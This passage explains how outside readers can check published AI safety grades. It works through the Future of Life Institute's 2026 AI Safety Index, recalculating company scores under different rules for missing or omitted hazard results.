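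The sceptic is right about most readers, so the cap on the grade matters more than anything printed below it. If people pass on only the letter, the school still sees a B instead of an A. Graders who expect this, and who think even a B is too generous, should publish the range instead of a letter.

Graders can also make it harder for developers to quote a grade without disclosing that some hazards were not measured. A web page or an advertisement needs only the second and third lines of the specimen: "B (4 of 6 hazards measured). Possible grades: D to A." MLCommons can restrict the use of its trademarks and publish corrections when a developer breaks its rules on advertising results. P's graders could use the same penalties against a developer who omits the words in brackets.

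The other lines are for the few people who read them. These readers may include a school district's purchasing officer, who may choose for hundreds of schools, and a journalist or rival developer, who can publicise a gap that ordinary buyers missed.

BenchRisk's list includes users who don't read disclaimers. AILuminate's questionnaire gives two remedies for this, which are to show the disclaimers wherever the results appear and to keep redesigning them until users can explain the benchmark's limitations. P's graders could easily apply the second remedy by showing the short version to a few dozen school staff, taking it away and asking which hazards have no result. Nobody could answer from "4 of 6" alone, so the short version probably also needs the words "no result for cyber misuse or manipulation".

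## Checking a published grade from outside

Few graders publish anything as explicit as the specimen for System P. Readers usually get a letter grade and a long report, and have to work out for themselves which hazards were not measured, a process that takes six steps.

1. Find the taxonomy and work out how the graders combine the scores.
2. Compare the taxonomy with a list that someone else wrote, such as the four risks in the EU's Code of Practice.
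3. Go through the detailed results and mark every blank, "N/A", "not available" and suspicious zero.
4. Work out which rule the graders used for each gap. If they don't state it, recompute the averages to see whether they include the gap.
5. Recalculate the grade under other rules.
6. Check whether the letter or the ranking changes.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is a good example to practise on because the Institute publishes the evidence sheets it gave its reviewers. The Institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks, particularly from AI. The Summer 2026 edition of the index, published in July, grades nine companies.

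### How the Institute arrives at a letter

The Institute's staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators, such as whether a company tests its models for dangerous capabilities. They used public documents available by 3 June 2026 and a survey answered by five of the nine companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai). Seven outside experts then read the evidence and gave each company a letter grade for each domain, though not every expert graded every domain. The table shows the results for the top four companies.

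| Domain | Indicators | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Current harms | 9 | B- | C | C | D- |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | B- | C+ | C | C- |
| Existential safety | 4 | D+ | D+ | D | F |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | B | C | C- | D+ |
| Information sharing | 10 | B+ | B- | B- | D+ |
| Overall | 37 | C+ (2.66) | C (2.28) | C (2.01) | D+ (1.32) |

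Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral got an F.

The scores use American grade points, with 4 for an A, 3 for a B, 2 for a C, 1 for a D and 0 for an F. A plus adds 0.3 and a minus subtracts 0.3. The Institute averages the reviewers' grades in each domain, then averages the six domain scores with equal weights. It seems to round down when it turns a score into a letter. Anthropic's 2.66 is a C+ because a B- starts at 2.7. OpenAI's 2.28 is a C on the scorecard because a C+ starts at 2.3, although the accompanying text lists it as a C+.

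The Institute sets no weights within a domain, so each reviewer decides which indicators matter most. If a reviewer weighted them equally, each of the four indicators for existential safety would count for about 4% of the overall grade, and each of the ten for information sharing would count for less than 2%. An outsider can recalculate the overall grade from the domain letter grades, but can't see how a reviewer weighted the indicators or how much the reviewers disagreed, because the Institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential.

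### Comparing the list with others

The Institute's sheet on dangerous capabilities has separate headings for biological and chemical weapons, cyber-attacks, automated AI research, scheming and misalignment, and manipulation. These match the Code's four risks fairly well, though nuclear and radiological weapons have no heading of their own. AILuminate's hazards are less visible. Privacy and child sexual exploitation, for example, appear in benchmarks and in the incident record, but no company gets a separate letter grade for either.

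Most of the indicators describe what a company does or publishes, and only the domain on current harms covers demonstrated outcomes. The Index is therefore better suited to judging companies than to choosing a chatbot.

The Future of Life Institute also admits to several limits:

- It relies mainly on public information, so it finds poor transparency hard to tell apart from poor practice. Z.ai, for instance, told the Institute that it has an internal strategy for existential risk but hasn't published one. It got an F for existential safety.
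- It can't assess what companies spend on protecting model weights from theft, because they rarely disclose it.
- It advises readers to treat benchmark results as "a floor rather than a comprehensive picture". Harms such as concentration of power and environmental costs are hard to measure, so the domain on current harms probably understates the total.

The Future of Life Institute's two-page summary includes none of these warnings, so anyone checking a grade needs the full report to see the grade's limits.

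### The grade without existential safety

The Institute included existential safety even though, by its own account, leading governance frameworks don't explicitly address it. A grader who built a taxonomy from those frameworks could easily have left it out. The table uses only the published letter grades to show how the top three companies would have scored without existential safety.

| Rule | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
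|---|---|---|---|
| All six domains | 2.55 (C+) | 2.10 (C) | 1.95 (C-) |
| Existential safety left out | 2.80 (B-) | 2.26 (C) | 2.14 (C) |
| Existential safety counted as an F | 2.33 (C+) | 1.88 (C-) | 1.78 (C-) |
| Range from F to A+ for existential safety | 2.33 to 3.05 (C+ to B) | 1.88 to 2.60 (C- to C+) | 1.78 to 2.50 (C- to C+) |
| Worst of the other five domains | C+ | C | C- |

Leaving the domain out raises Anthropic's grade from a C+ to a B-. Counting it as an F makes the grade too low by about as much, since Anthropic's actual grade in that domain is a D+. Leaving the domain out raises grades the most under the worst-category rule. With all six domains included, that rule would give Anthropic and OpenAI a D+ and Google DeepMind a D.

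The first row differs from the published scores of 2.66, 2.28 and 2.01 because it is calculated from letter grades, which are less precise. Domain scores of 2.3 and 2.6 both appear as a C+, which counts as 2.3 in this calculation. Google DeepMind's calculated average falls below a C, the grade for its published score of 2.01. For all nine companies, the average calculated from letters is lower than the published score, as would be expected if the Institute always rounds down.

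A reader can get a more accurate estimate by starting from the published score. Anthropic's six domain scores must add up to 6 × 2.66 = 15.96. The domain graded D+ has a score from 1.3 to just under 1.7, so the other five total 14.26 to 14.66 and average 2.85 to 2.93, which is still a B-. The same calculation gives OpenAI an average of 2.40 to 2.48, which raises its grade from C to C+, a change that doesn't show up when calculating from the letter grades alone. Google DeepMind averages 2.15 to 2.21 and stays at a C.

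The Institute's finding that no company scored above a C+ would then have been false. Every company's score would have gone up, because none has a lower letter grade in any other domain.

Judging by the letter grades alone, no choice of domain weights could reverse the ranking of the top four. In all six domains, Anthropic equals or beats OpenAI, OpenAI equals or beats Google DeepMind, and Google DeepMind beats Meta. But the Institute reports that OpenAI leads in risk assessment, where both it and Anthropic have a C+, so a reader who put nearly all the weight on that domain would rank OpenAI first. Lower down, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud are only 0.01 apart and could easily swap places.

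If the Institute had never measured existential safety, the Index would still have been almost as useful for picking the best of these companies, but it would have misled anyone using it to decide whether any of them is safe enough.

Whether a reader can detect an omission also depends on the grading scale. The Future of Life Institute's web page for the Index describes a simpler scale with no pluses or minuses. If the Institute rounded down on that scale, Anthropic would get a C with or without existential safety, so a reader couldn't tell from the letter that the category had been left out.

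### Blank results for current harms

Four of the nine indicators for current harms are sets of benchmark results: HELM Safety, AIR-Bench, a trustworthiness benchmark called TrustLLM, and six tests from the Center for AI Safety. All four are marked "Not available" for Meta's flagship model, Muse Spark.

The scale on the reviewers' grading sheet runs from A ("No meaningful safety failures") to F ("Widespread failures") and doesn't mention missing results, so one reviewer could have ignored Meta's gaps while another held them against the company. Meta got a D-, and the published comments on it are about harm to children, including a $375 million penalty in New Mexico. A reader can't tell whether the missing benchmarks affected the grade.

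The missing results could change Meta's overall letter grade but not its rank. Its overall score would be about 1.15 (a D) if it got an F for the whole domain, and about 1.92 (a C-) if it got an A+. In either case Meta would be fourth, between Google DeepMind at 2.01 and Z.ai at 0.88.

Smaller gaps are easier to miss. Alibaba's model has "N/A" for one of the six tests from the Center for AI Safety, the one that measures how often attackers can make an AI agent misbehave. The model's printed average is 56.32, where lower is safer. The other five scores add up to 281.6, and 281.6 ÷ 5 = 56.32, so the average leaves out the missing test.

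This favors Alibaba, because most models do badly on that test. The other seven models average 71.7 on it. If Alibaba's model had scored the same, its overall average would be 58.9, and it would drop from fifth to sixth of the eight models, behind Google DeepMind's. Depending on the missing score, its average could be anywhere from 46.9 to 63.6, placing it anywhere from third to seventh. One reviewer called Alibaba's benchmark results "stronger than expected".

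Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 0.00 on BBQ, the social bias test that is one of the five parts of HELM Safety. Its printed average of 0.87 is the average of the other four parts, so the zero must have been treated as missing. Counting the zero would lower the average to 0.70 and move Gemini from joint fourth to seventh. Treating it as missing is probably right, because BBQ is a multiple-choice test that counts only exact matches. A model that answered in the wrong format could get zero however fair its answers were. But the sheet doesn't explain the choice, and a reviewer could have counted the zero as a real score.

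Recomputing averages can also expose errors. Gemini's printed average on AIR-Bench is 0.77, but its scores for the four parts range from 0.81 to 0.85. A weighted average cannot be lower than every score it combines, so at least one of these figures must be wrong.

### Missing evaluations in risk assessment

The sheet on dangerous capabilities uses "Not Mentioned" where the Institute found no evaluation of a company's flagship model.

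| Company | Headings with an evaluation | Missing | Letter for risk assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5 of 5 | None | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 5 of 5 | None | C+ |
| OpenAI | 4 of 5 | Manipulation | C+ |
| Meta | 4 of 5 | Manipulation | D+ |
| xAI | 4 of 5 | Automated AI research | D- |
| Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral | 0 of 5 | All | F |

The count includes misalignment tests from Meta and manipulation tests from xAI that the companies report under other headings. It excludes Z.ai's public cyber benchmark score because the Institute notes that Z.ai didn't present the score as a risk assessment.

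Here the reviewers did have guidance on missing evidence. The scale defines an F as "No credible assessment; serious harm uncontrolled." A company that has published no evaluations therefore gets the same letter as one whose tests show a danger it can't control. Like a low transparency score, DeepSeek's F isn't evidence that its model is more dangerous than Meta's.

Two of the domain's six indicators are blank for every flagship model. No company reported a human uplift trial, an experiment that measures how much a model helps people cause harm, and none reported an independent review of its safety evaluations. These gaps may have lowered every company's grade, but they can't explain why one company ranks above another.

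OpenAI's missing manipulation evaluation is more surprising, because OpenAI has the highest score in this domain and two reviewers singled it out for the breadth of its risk coverage. The sheet lists no such evaluation for its model, GPT-5.5, but lists one each for Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's models. The published comments mention this gap for Meta but not for OpenAI. OpenAI's range of outside testers, which is also part of this domain, may have impressed the reviewers. Still, a reader who relied on the comments would misjudge which hazards OpenAI had tested for.

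### Several rules in one grade

The Institute has no single rule for missing information. The evidence behind one overall letter can involve at least five.

| Gap | What happens to it | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| No information on a company's whistleblowing policy | Scored as zero | Mistral says it has a policy but hasn't published it, and averages 0.5 out of 10 |
| No information on outside access to fine-tuning or model weights | Treated as no access, the safer answer | A silent company gains |
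| No 2026 survey from xAI | Its Winter 2025 answers on whistleblowing used instead | xAI averages 1.0 out of 10 |
| One missing test for Alibaba | Left out of the average | Alibaba probably gains |
| Four missing benchmarks for Meta | Left to the reviewers | Unknown |

Some of these choices are easy to defend individually. If a company doesn't mention releasing its weights, it probably hasn't released them, because a public release is hard to miss. But the effect of not answering depends on which question a company ignores, and the overall letter grade doesn't show this.

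Leaving the decision to reviewers adds another source of variation, because some can judge the same lack of evidence more favorably than others. For governance and accountability, some reviewers found "not much to evaluate" at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers there. All three companies got an F.

### When a gap should change a reader's mind

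Most gaps in a long report matter little, but some are large enough that a plausible value for the missing result would change the ranking, as it would for Alibaba on the Center for AI Safety's tests. The effect may shrink as graders combine more results. Those tests are one of nine indicators for current harms, which is one of six domains, so a difference of one place in that ranking probably had little effect on Alibaba's overall grade.

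A gap in measuring a severe hazard matters even if the ranking stays the same. Removing existential safety from the grade leaves the top four companies in the same order but hides that even the best got a D+ in that domain. The Institute couldn't fill one such gap, the security of model weights. A thief who copied a model's weights could remove its safeguards, yet a company with poor security could still earn a good grade.

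Readers should be most suspicious when the graded party chose the list of hazards. The Institute chooses the domains it grades, but companies choose which dangers to test their own models for. According to the Institute's summaries of their safety frameworks, Anthropic and Google DeepMind list harmful manipulation as a risk, and both reported an evaluation of it. The summaries for OpenAI and Meta don't list it, and neither company reported evaluating it. Four companies are too few to prove that the lists caused the gaps. But a reader who checked OpenAI's tests only against OpenAI's own list of risks would not have noticed that manipulation was missing.
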